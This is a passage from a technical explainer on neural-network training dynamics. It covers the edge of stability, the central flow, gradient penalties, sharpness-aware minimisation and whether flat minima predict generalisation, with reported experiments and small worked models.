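| 5 | −0.182 | 0.017 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.036 | 4.02 |
| 15 | −0.198 | 0.020 | 3.80 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.006 | 3.71 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 3.68 |

The loss rises sevenfold before it falls. The oscillation is largest at step 10, just before the last column drops below 4, and then shrinks. Nothing in this model raises the sharpness again, so there is no second cycle.

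Training does not always end with sharpness so close to 2/h. A run from a = 2, b = 0 with the same learning rate ends at a sharpness of 2.61. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that such wide gaps are common in matrix factorisation and two-layer networks, whereas deep networks end just below 2/h. They construct a simple function that behaves like deep networks, and prove that its final sharpness is close to 2/h for starting points within a large region.

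### The central flow

The details of the cycle are hard to predict. Even with one unstable direction, they depend sensitively on the starting point, and with several, the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over the oscillation and look for a smooth path that the average parameters follow, which they call the central flow.

Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the second term, because x is positive as often as it is negative. The third term remains, with x² replaced by its average σ². In the time units of gradient flow, the average parameters follow

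dθ̄/dt = −∇E − ½σ²∇S

The size of the oscillation, σ², is still unknown. The measurements supply the missing condition, since S stays near 2/h. By the chain rule, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = ∇S·dθ̄/dt = −∇S·∇E − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the reduction caused by the oscillation. Setting the sum to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇E)/‖∇S‖²

and substituting this into the flow gives

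dθ̄/dt = −∇E + ((∇S·∇E)/‖∇S‖²)∇S

This is gradient flow without its component along ∇S. Training moves along the boundary S = 2/h and reduces the loss only in directions that do not raise the sharpness. If gradient flow would lower S by itself, the formula for σ² gives a negative number, which is impossible for an average of squares. In that case the oscillation stops and training follows gradient flow away from the boundary.

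A loss with two parameters shows why the average of x² must be this value. Let E = sx²/2 − cs, where c is a positive constant. The valley floor is at x = 0, s is the sharpness there, and the term −cs pushes s up. Each step of gradient descent changes s by h(c − x²/2). If s neither rises nor falls over a long run, these changes average zero, so x² averages 2c, whatever the shape of the individual oscillations. The formula for σ² gives the same value.

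When several eigenvalues reach 2/h, a matrix Σ describing the oscillations in all unstable directions replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues determine Σ from three conditions: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/h, oscillation may occur only in directions whose eigenvalues have reached 2/h, and no direction may have negative variance.

The derivation is informal and takes the upper limit on sharpness from experiment. The central flow therefore predicts the path of training after sharpness stops rising, but does not explain why it stops. Self-stabilisation explains why, and Damian, Nichani and Lee proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent follows nearly the same constrained path.

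### How well the central flow predicts real training

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights on six kinds of network. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified images from a subset of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. In the run they describe most fully, which trained a vision transformer with h = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900 and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout, but kept moving further from gradient flow.

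The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction, even though the oscillations looked erratic. It can therefore predict the smoothed training loss, which is the loss on the central flow plus σ²/h when one direction is unstable. The loss on the central flow never rises, so the jumps in the training loss come from the parameters bouncing between the walls of a valley as they steadily descend along its floor.

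The central flow became less accurate as the learning rate increased. At very large learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverged in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. The flow was also less accurate when activations had kinks, as ReLU does, when spikes were very large, and when a third-order expansion approximated the loss too crudely. The last two problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

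Cohen and colleagues tested the modified loss on the same kind of problem. It was slightly more accurate than gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. In these networks, implicit gradient regularisation therefore accounts for only a small part of the learning rate's effect. On the central flow, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and the ceiling on sharpness. Only the ceiling determines how the path differs from gradient flow's.

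Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for full-batch RMSProp. RMSProp rescales each parameter, and the curvature of the loss after this rescaling again has a fixed ceiling. In the small-step theory RMSProp works against flatness, but at the edge of stability its oscillations reduce curvature. When the researchers removed this curvature reduction from the flow, it moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. The sign of the first-order correction is therefore a poor guide to how flat RMSProp's solutions are once oscillations begin.

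### Low norm against low sharpness

A limit on sharpness forces training away from the solution that gradient flow would reach, which may have its own advantages. In several simple models, gradient flow tends to find weights with a small norm. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares the two biases by training the same network from the same starting weights at many learning rates and measuring the final sharpness and ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights).

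The results changed abruptly at a critical learning rate of about 2/S_max, where S_max is the highest sharpness on the path of gradient flow. Below this value, the learning rate had almost no effect on the final sharpness and norm. As the learning rate increased above it, the final sharpness fell in inverse proportion and the norm rose roughly linearly. The pattern held for fully connected and convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Other norms also rose.

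A small model from the same work shows how the conflict arises. The network computes f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ and is trained on one example. Suppose the example's inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the correct answer is 2. Every solution then satisfies w₁² + 2w₂² = 2 and has sharpness 4w₁² + 16w₂².

| Solution | w₁² | w₂² | w₁² + w₂² | Sharpness | Stable for h below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.125 |
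| Intermediate | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 0.167 |
| Flattest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The lowest-norm solution relies on the larger input, because a small weight on that input is enough. But a large input also magnifies the effect of any change in its weight, which makes the solution sharp. From small, equal starting weights, gradient flow ends closer to the lowest-norm solution, but that solution is unstable at learning rates above 0.125. This conflict between low norm and flatness could not occur in the model abx, because a² + b² is both the squared norm and the sharpness.

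These solutions also compute different functions: on a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the lowest-norm solution outputs 0 and the flattest outputs 2. Which is better depends on the task. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* proves that in this regression model neither solution minimises expected error, though the lowest-norm solution does better than the flattest. In a similar classification model, the flattest solution does better.

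In the network experiments, learning rates below the critical value never gave the lowest test loss. With 5,000 MNIST images and squared error, test loss was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose again at higher ones. On CIFAR-10, this pattern was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared error. The learning rate changed sharpness and norm together, so these runs cannot show which of the two affected test loss, or whether either did.

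### Exceptions: adversarial training, minibatches and language models

Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to raise a network's loss, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) found that sharpness first rose as usual but then oscillated with a downward trend, to values far below 2/h. This happened across several architectures, datasets and methods of altering the inputs. They measured curvature with the altered inputs held fixed, although in training those inputs change whenever the weights do. The measure therefore misses part of the curvature that affects each step, which may partly explain the gap between the measured sharpness and 2/h. They also analysed a simplified model that settles well below 2/h, so training need not reach that upper limit.

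Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, with minibatches, sharpness does not settle at a value predictable from the learning rate and batch size, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower it. They found a looser counterpart of the edge of stability. At the learning rate and batch size used, a step sometimes raised the expected training loss and sometimes lowered it, but a smaller step or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently. The stability bound of Wu and colleagues would predict the actual sharpness only if training stayed close to the bound.

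It is also unclear whether minibatch training has a central flow. In full-batch training, a deterministic oscillation averages out to a single smooth path. Batch noise pushes each run in a different direction, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that all runs oscillate around one common path. They suggest that a flow might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it cannot predict the weights.

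The transformer trained on WikiText-2 reached the edge of stability under full-batch training, so this can happen in language modelling. Unlike many of the image classifiers, it departed from gradient flow before its sharpness reached 2/h. The sequence models in the central-flow experiments were small and learned an artificial sorting task. Cohen and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger scales because others have observed the edge of stability in large image and translation models, but they lacked the resources to test the flow there. Large language models also differ from these experiments in using minibatches, AdamW and a changing learning rate, so the results do not predict their sharpness.

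### What can be predicted, and at what cost

The cost of a prediction depends on how much of the training run it covers.

| Quantity | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on sharpness in full-batch training | The learning rate and momentum |
| Learning rate at which the ceiling takes effect | A run of gradient flow, with repeated measurements of sharpness |
| Smoothed path, smoothed loss and size of oscillations | The central flow, with top eigenvectors and third derivatives at every step |
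| Timing of individual loss spikes | No reliable method when several directions are unstable |
| Sharpness in minibatch training | Measurements during the run, since theory gives mainly upper limits and the direction of change |

The ceiling is trivial to calculate, but it predicts the final sharpness only if training reaches it. Finding out in advance whether it will requires following gradient flow, which for the VGG network would take at least fifty times as many steps as training at h = 0.16.

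The principal flow requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each step of the simulation, which is impossible for a large network. The central flow needs only those at the edge of stability, but the computation per step grows with the square of their number, and the eigenvectors must be recomputed as the parameters move. Each step therefore takes far more computation than a step of gradient descent, so predicting a network's path this way takes more computation than training it. Averaging the weights over recent steps gives a rough estimate of the smoothed path with little computation, but only after those training steps are complete.

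Even an exact central flow would describe only the path through parameter space. It treats the loss as a given function, without using the fact that the loss comes from a neural network. Cohen and colleagues point out that the flow shows how strongly the learning rate penalises sharpness, but not how this penalty affects what the network learns.

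## Training experiments: can the bias be predicted and set?

If the modified loss describes a real bias, researchers should be able to strengthen that bias on purpose and predict the result. The simplest way is to raise the learning rate, but this also speeds up training and lowers the limit on sharpness. Adding the modified loss's penalty to the training loss explicitly, while keeping the learning rate small, isolates the penalty's effect better.

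### The learning rate and the explicit penalty

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among the networks that classified every training image correctly, wider networks and those trained with larger learning rates had smaller mean squared gradients and higher test accuracy. Networks trained with larger learning rates also lost less accuracy when random noise disturbed their weights.

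Gradients shrink during training, so the result could depend on when they are measured. Barrett and Dherin compared networks at the step where each had its highest test accuracy. As controls, they also compared them after equal numbers of steps and after equal training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate h. In long enough runs, the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss was smaller for larger learning rates in all three comparisons. This ratio is more informative than the gradient alone, which can be small just because the loss is small. Near a minimum with squared error and one curved direction, the ratio is proportional to the curvature.

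The result for width is weaker. The widest networks have about 200 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so the mean squared gradient would fall about 200-fold even if the gradient norm stayed the same.

The effect of the learning rate also has several possible causes. Most of the runs used batches of 32, so a larger h also strengthened the penalty on disagreement between batches. Barrett and Dherin found the same pattern with full batches, so batch noise cannot be the only cause, but the stability limit of 2/h remains a possible one.

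They therefore trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a multiple of ‖∇E‖² added to the loss, which they call explicit gradient regularisation. This raised test accuracy by more than 12 percent. They present the result as an initial demonstration. The baseline must have been weak, because Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, reached 95.7% with the same kind of network and ordinary SGD, which leaves no room for a gain of that size. The experiment shows that the penalty can improve a poorly performing training procedure, but not that it improves a well-tuned one.

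The modified loss for minibatch training contains the penalty (h/4m)Σ‖∇Eₖ‖², where h is the learning rate. Smith and colleagues replaced h in this penalty with a separate coefficient μ, added the penalty to the loss and trained at a learning rate of 1/512, which is too small to give the benefit seen at large learning rates. If the penalty explains that benefit, the best μ should equal the best learning rate in ordinary training.

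For a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, trained for 6,400 epochs without momentum or batch normalisation, both optima were 1/64. The penalty also removed most of the reason to use a large learning rate. Without it, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With μ = 1/64, a learning rate of 1/256 was best for both.

The match was worse in a second experiment, which trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The best learning rate was 1/32, but the best μ was 1/4, eight times as large. Accuracy with the penalty matched that of the best learning rate at about μ = 1/16 and was higher still at μ = 1/4. The theory is therefore better at predicting which penalty will help than how strong it should be.

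Two other predictions held on both datasets. Different batch sizes gave similar accuracy when the ratio of μ to batch size was the same. In the test with n small steps per batch, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, although training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on the size of the small steps and not on their sum, as the modified loss predicts.

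These experiments are good evidence that the penalty improves test accuracy, but weaker evidence that flatness does. Smith and colleagues tracked the size of the penalty, not the Hessian, and the penalty depends on how much gradients differ between batches as well as on the slope of the loss.

### Full-batch training without noise

If the penalty explains the benefit of minibatches, their randomness should be unnecessary. Geiping and colleagues tested this by trying to match SGD's performance using full-batch training. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 for 300 epochs. They switched to computing the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step and changed the training procedure in stages. Most rows in the table are averages over five runs.

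| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty added, over blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| Learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.68% |

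Gradient clipping limits the length of the full gradient, here to 0.25, so that no single step moves the parameters too far. The penalty is the one Smith and colleagues used, and its coefficient is set from the learning rate, following the theory.

Most of the original 20-point gap came from optimisation. Longer training recovered 11.9 points and clipping another 6.5, after which the training loss was similar to SGD's. The penalty and the doubled learning rate recovered the last 1.8. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, so the penalty was necessary for this last gain. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already contains it implicitly.

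The runs in the table still used random crops and reflections of the images. To remove this remaining randomness, Geiping and colleagues used a fixed dataset containing ten altered versions of each image. Full-batch training on it reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, and SGD with a retuned learning rate reached 90.07%.

The same procedure matched or slightly exceeded SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet. On VGG-16, after the researchers adjusted the clipping, it reached 93.91% against SGD's 94.42%, a difference within the variation between runs. These architectures are a useful check because they had developed the settings on ResNet-18.

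These networks therefore do not need random gradients to reach high accuracy on this task, and the slow noise-driven drift along the manifold of minima cannot be the main reason they generalise. But the penalty in these experiments uses gradients from separate blocks of images, so, like minibatch training, it favours solutions where those gradients are small in every block. All the full-batch runs also had the implicit full-batch penalty (h/4)‖∇E‖², which did not close the gap by itself.

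Simple random noise was also a poor substitute for minibatches. In the original 300-step setting, adding random numbers to the full gradient reduced accuracy to 61.41%, while multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79.25%. This fits the theories in which the structure of minibatch noise matters as well as its size.

The evidence that flatness produced the gain is limited. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions and found that clipping and the penalty were associated with flatter curves. Such curves mostly reflect average curvature and give little information about the largest eigenvalue.

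### How SAM works

Geiping and colleagues avoided computing the Hessian by approximating the gradient of the penalty with two ordinary gradients:

H∇E(θ) ≈ [∇E(θ + δ∇E(θ)) − ∇E(θ)]/δ

Here δ is a small number. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also takes a gradient at a nearby point uphill, but uses it directly. Each step has two parts. The algorithm first finds the point at distance ρ in the direction of the gradient,

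θ′ = θ + ρ∇E(θ)/‖∇E(θ)‖

and then updates the original parameters with the gradient from there:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − h∇E(θ′)

SAM is designed to minimise the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. The uphill step finds a first-order approximation of that highest point. Since each SAM update needs two gradients, it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training update.

Expanding the second gradient shows how SAM relates to the explicit penalty:

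∇E(θ′) ≈ ∇E + ρH∇E/‖∇E‖ = ∇(E + ρ‖∇E‖)

To first order in ρ, SAM therefore penalises the gradient norm, whereas gradient descent implicitly penalises its square. The difference is large near a minimum, because SAM's penalty adds the same term to the gradient as a squared penalty with coefficient ρ/(2‖∇E‖), which grows as the gradient shrinks. With ρ = 0.05 and a gradient norm of 1, this coefficient is 0.025, the same as gradient descent's implicit coefficient h/4 at h = 0.1. When the gradient norm falls to 0.01, SAM's coefficient is 100 times as large.

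SAM therefore does not settle at a minimum when its learning rate and ρ are fixed. On the parabola E = λθ²/2, it ends up jumping between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, each hλρ/(2 − hλ) away from it. In a model with many minima, this jumping keeps the parameters moving along the valley of minima.

The two-parameter model f(x) = abx, with x = y = 1, shows the result. Near the curve of minima, the uphill step moves the parameters a distance ρ across the valley, where the gradient contains the additional term ½ρ²∇S, with S again the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The same term lowers sharpness at the edge of stability, but there the displacement comes from an oscillation, while in SAM it is part of the algorithm. To leading order, each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − 2hρ².

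Suppose full-batch SAM starts very close to the sharp minimum (2, 0.5), with h = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. The imbalance halves about every 240 to 280 steps, slightly faster than the leading term predicts because of the jumps. After 1,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue has fallen from 4.25 to about 2.02. Gradient descent from the same point would hardly change the eigenvalue.

SAM also becomes unstable at lower curvature than gradient descent. Chang and Khanna treat the loss as quadratic and replace the changing gradient norm in SAM's update with a constant α. Training then behaves as if each curvature λ were λ + (ρ/α)λ². With a step size of h = 0.1, gradient descent is stable up to λ = 20, but SAM with ρ/α = 0.05 is stable only up to about 12.4. The gradient norm shrinks near a minimum, so a theory with constant α is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

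### Why SAM helps

Lower sharpness does not fully explain SAM's advantage. Chang and Khanna cite 2023 experiments by Wen and colleagues in which SAM reached minima that generalised better than others of equal flatness. Chang and Khanna study this using the same artificial task, in which the inputs are lists of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two.

We can work out two solutions to this task for a two-layer ReLU network with biases and inputs of length 24. The general solution has four hidden neurons, one for each combination of signs in the first two positions, and gives the correct answer on every input. The memorising solution has one neuron per training example, which responds only to that example, so the network outputs zero on every new input.

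If each neuron's weights are balanced and the loss is half the mean squared error, both solutions have a Hessian trace of 10, the lowest possible for any solution that fits the data. With 100 training examples spread evenly over the four combinations, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 0.1 for the memorising solution and at least 1.4 for the general one.

In this network, minimising only the trace would not favour the general solution, and minimising only the largest eigenvalue would favour memorisation. Neither kind of flatness can therefore explain a preference for the general solution.

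Chang and Khanna instead extend their coherence argument to SAM, arguing that it favours features shared by many examples even more strongly than SGD does. They call this preference a simplicity bias. But their instability condition for SGD depends on coherence divided by the largest eigenvalue, and this ratio is the same for both solutions in the calculation above, so the condition does not distinguish between them. The path training takes from its starting point may matter more than the stability of the solutions it could reach.

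Geiping and colleagues found no significant gain from SAM in full-batch training, although penalising the gradients of separate blocks of data did help. SAM's usual benefit may therefore depend on applying it to small batches, where each uphill step is computed from only a few examples.

### What each control changes besides flatness

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and its effect on flatness is the easiest to misread. Many networks have normalisation layers, which rescale activations so that multiplying the preceding weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. Doubling those weights halves their gradient and divides their Hessian by four. Weight decay makes those weights smaller, so it raises the measured sharpness without changing the function.

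Weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, because the same step turns a short weight vector further than a long one. If rescaling the weight vector w leaves the network's output unchanged, the gradient is perpendicular to w, so each gradient step with learning rate h adds h²‖∇E‖² to the squared length of w. Weight decay with coefficient c removes about 2hc‖w‖². When the two balance, each step turns the weights by about √(2hc) radians. For h = 0.1 and c = 0.0005, without momentum, this is 0.01 radians, whatever the size of the gradient. Geiping and colleagues note that weight decay kept the effective learning rate from falling in their full-batch runs, even though their schedule lowered the nominal rate.

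The other controls have side effects too.

| Control | Effect on flatness | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate | Stronger implicit penalty in SGD and a lower stability limit | Speed of training, size of the weights, strength of noise-driven drift |
| Smaller batches | Stronger penalty on disagreement between batches | Number of updates per epoch, statistics used in batch normalisation |
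| Explicit gradient penalty | Penalises slope with a coefficient independent of h | Computation per step; fit to the training data if the penalty is strong |
| SAM | Lowers sharpness through a displacement of size ρ | Twice the computation per step, possibly which features the network learns |
| Weight decay with normalisation | Raises measured sharpness by shrinking weights | Effective learning rate |

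The explicit penalty is the best control for testing the modified loss, because the experimenter can hold the learning rate and batch size fixed. Smith and colleagues found that differentiating the exact penalty made training 5 to 10 times slower, although the approximation with two gradients reduces the slowdown.

Each of these controls changes other things besides flatness. If several controls with different side effects produce the same result, that is better evidence that flatness is the cause than a large effect from any one control.

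### Tests on language models

In language modelling, implicit bias can matter even with unlimited training data. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied models that had almost reached the lowest possible pretraining loss. They trained the models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Some text came from simple random grammars and some from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens.

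Liu and colleagues trained models with between 2 million and 730 million parameters. Performance on later classification tasks continued to improve after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. When they added an objective designed to spoil later performance, the resulting models had equal pretraining loss but did worse on the later tasks. Among models with the same loss, those with a lower Hessian trace tended to perform better.

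These experiments show that pretraining loss does not determine what a model can learn afterwards. Flatness may not be the cause, because changing the model size, training time or added objective affects more than flatness. Liu and colleagues prove that minibatch SGD favours a lower trace in this setting, since its noise persists even when the predicted probabilities are correct. But they trained their models with AdamW, which the theorem does not cover.

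In a more recent study, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed flatness in several ways. They pretrained language models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They compared AdamW with SAM, then varied AdamW's peak learning rate and the length of the final phase in which the learning rate falls. They fine-tuned each model on a new dataset and measured forgetting as the model's loss on the pretraining data. Since a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, they compared models at equal fine-tuning loss.

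In models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM. To check whether the difference arose because SAM learned more slowly and had in effect stopped training earlier, Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less.

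The other two controls had similar effects. Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting even when they made the base model worse. In a related test that stored each weight in 4 bits, quality fell least at a learning rate ten times the one that gave the best base model. Forgetting was lowest when the learning rate fell over the last 5% of training, although pretraining loss was best when it fell over the last 20%. A plausible reason is that sharpness rises again once the learning rate falls, as Cohen and colleagues observed in full-batch training.

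Watts and colleagues also checked whether curvature could account for the result. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, a quadratic approximation gives

forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. SAM and higher learning rates both reduced the curvature along Δ. The approximation usually overestimated the forgetting, and by more for models trained on more tokens, so low curvature explains why forgetting was limited better than it explains the exact amount. Watts and colleagues conclude that the gain came from flatter base models and not from smaller movements during fine-tuning. The drop in curvature does not by itself prove this, because forgetting also depends on the length of Δ. The direction of Δ also differs between base models, so the measurement describes a model together with its fine-tuning run.

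To reduce the computation SAM requires, Watts and colleagues tried using it only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate was falling. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation, compared with about 100% when SAM was used throughout. They then applied the same idea to OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that its developers had pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its training for another 50 billion tokens, with either SAM or the standard optimiser.

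The two base models had nearly equal benchmark averages, 42.9 for SAM and 43.2 for the standard optimiser. After fine-tuning, the SAM model lost 31% less benchmark performance than the standard model on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a dataset of instructions. With weights stored in 4 bits, it lost 40% less. The exception was fine-tuning on music data, where SAM did not reduce forgetting according to the paper's conclusion, although the results section describes SAM as more robust on all four datasets.

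Developers can therefore deliberately shift the bias in small language models in the direction the theory predicts, but they cannot yet calculate the size of the effect in advance. Watts and colleagues chose ρ = 0.05 from small trial runs, and the theory they cite for the effect of the learning rate describes full-batch gradient descent, not minibatch AdamW. They tested supervised fine-tuning and 4-bit storage, but not whether flatter base models also change less under reinforcement learning or training on human preferences.

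## Measurements: does flatness predict generalisation?

Every way of training a flatter network also changes something else, so researchers have tried to test whether flatness predicts generalisation by comparing many networks that are already trained. They measure the sharpness of each network and check whether the flatter ones make fewer errors on new data. The result means little unless the sharpness measure reflects what a network computes, and the usual measures do so only partly.

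### The rescaling objection

In the model f(x) = abx, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 turns the minimum (a, b) = (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). The Hessian trace rises from 2 to 100.01, but the function stays the same, so its error on any test set does too.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum sharper without changing the network's output. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent minima where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace are arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so the number of sharp directions also depends on how the weights are scaled.

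Measuring how far the loss can rise within a small distance of the minimum fails too. Rescaling can shrink one layer's weights until a shift of the permitted size sets them all to zero, which makes the network's output constant. The choice of units also matters, since writing a parameter θ as 10η multiplies the curvature by 100.

The proof shows that sharp equivalents exist, but training may never reach them. Sharpness could still correlate with test error among the networks people train, and the paper acknowledges earlier observations that it does.

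A preference for flatness affects a model's behaviour only when it selects between different functions. It does this in the model w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, whose solutions disagree on new inputs, but not in the model abx, whose solutions all compute the same function. In real training, a fall in the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue can result from both rescaling and a change of function, and neither measure separates the two.

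### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

One reply is to measure each shift relative to the size of the weight it changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, test a measure of this kind called adaptive sharpness. In the version they use most, it is the largest rise in loss when every weight wᵢ may change by at most ρ|wᵢ|:

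max E(w + δ) − E(w), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every i

With ρ = 0.1, each weight may change by up to 10%. In the model abx, the worst case raises both a and b by 10%, so the product rises from 1 to 1.21 and the loss from 0 to 0.022. This holds at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For small ρ, the average-case version depends on the sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ² instead of the trace, and in this model that sum is also the same at every minimum, equal to 2.

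Adaptive sharpness removes the rescaling objection, but under cross-entropy it still depends on how confident a classifier is. Suppose a model with one weight w gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 5 this is 99.3%, and at w = 10 it is 99.995%. The predicted class is the same, but the curvature multiplied by w² falls from 0.166 to 0.0045, a factor of 37. A classifier that keeps training after fitting every example can therefore become flatter just by growing more confident. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by also measuring sharpness after dividing the network's outputs by their standard deviation across classes.

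### The case for sharpness in 2019

The strongest correlational evidence that flatness predicts generalisation came from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019). Jiang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), 2,187 in all. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 so that differences in training loss would not account for the results. For each network they computed 40 candidate measures and compared them with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

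Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A high τ can be misleading, because they calculate that a measure which detected only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings.

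| Measure | Overall τ | Average τ, one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Worst-case sharpness, same shift for all weights | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on each layer's largest singular value | −0.537 | −0.434 |
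| Depth alone (hypothetical) | 0.362 | 0.11 |

The sharpness measures did best overall. The best one had a τ of 0.484, which means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. Its τ varied with the setting, from 0.824 for depth and 0.762 for the learning rate down to 0.148 for dropout. When the measure used the same shift for all weights, the τ for dropout was −0.359, so the flatter networks tended to have the larger generalisation gap.

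A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from the same study, on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. For each one, it found at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Larger models and shifted data

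Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the tests to transformers, larger datasets and data that differed from the training set. They compared only networks with the same architecture, and measured sharpness on the same training examples. The image models included CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. The language model was BERT, which they tested on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A positive correlation in the table means sharper networks made more errors.

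| Networks | Number | What varied | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 56 | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, training time, weight decay, augmentation | No useful correlation | Negative |
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | Random seed | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
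| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | 0.30 and −0.36 | No clear trend |
| Vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | −0.68 without output scaling | No clear trend |

The shifted data for the image models included sketches, artistic renderings and photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Flatter CLIP models did consistently worse on these images. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this. Higher learning rates tended to produce flatter models, but they also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features make it robust.

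Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but the correlation became weak or negative when all the ResNets were pooled. Sharpness tracked the learning rate in these experiments, and the learning rate can help or harm generalisation depending on the task. The BERT models differed only in their random seed, so no difference in training settings could affect both sharpness and error. Among these models, the correlation almost disappeared.

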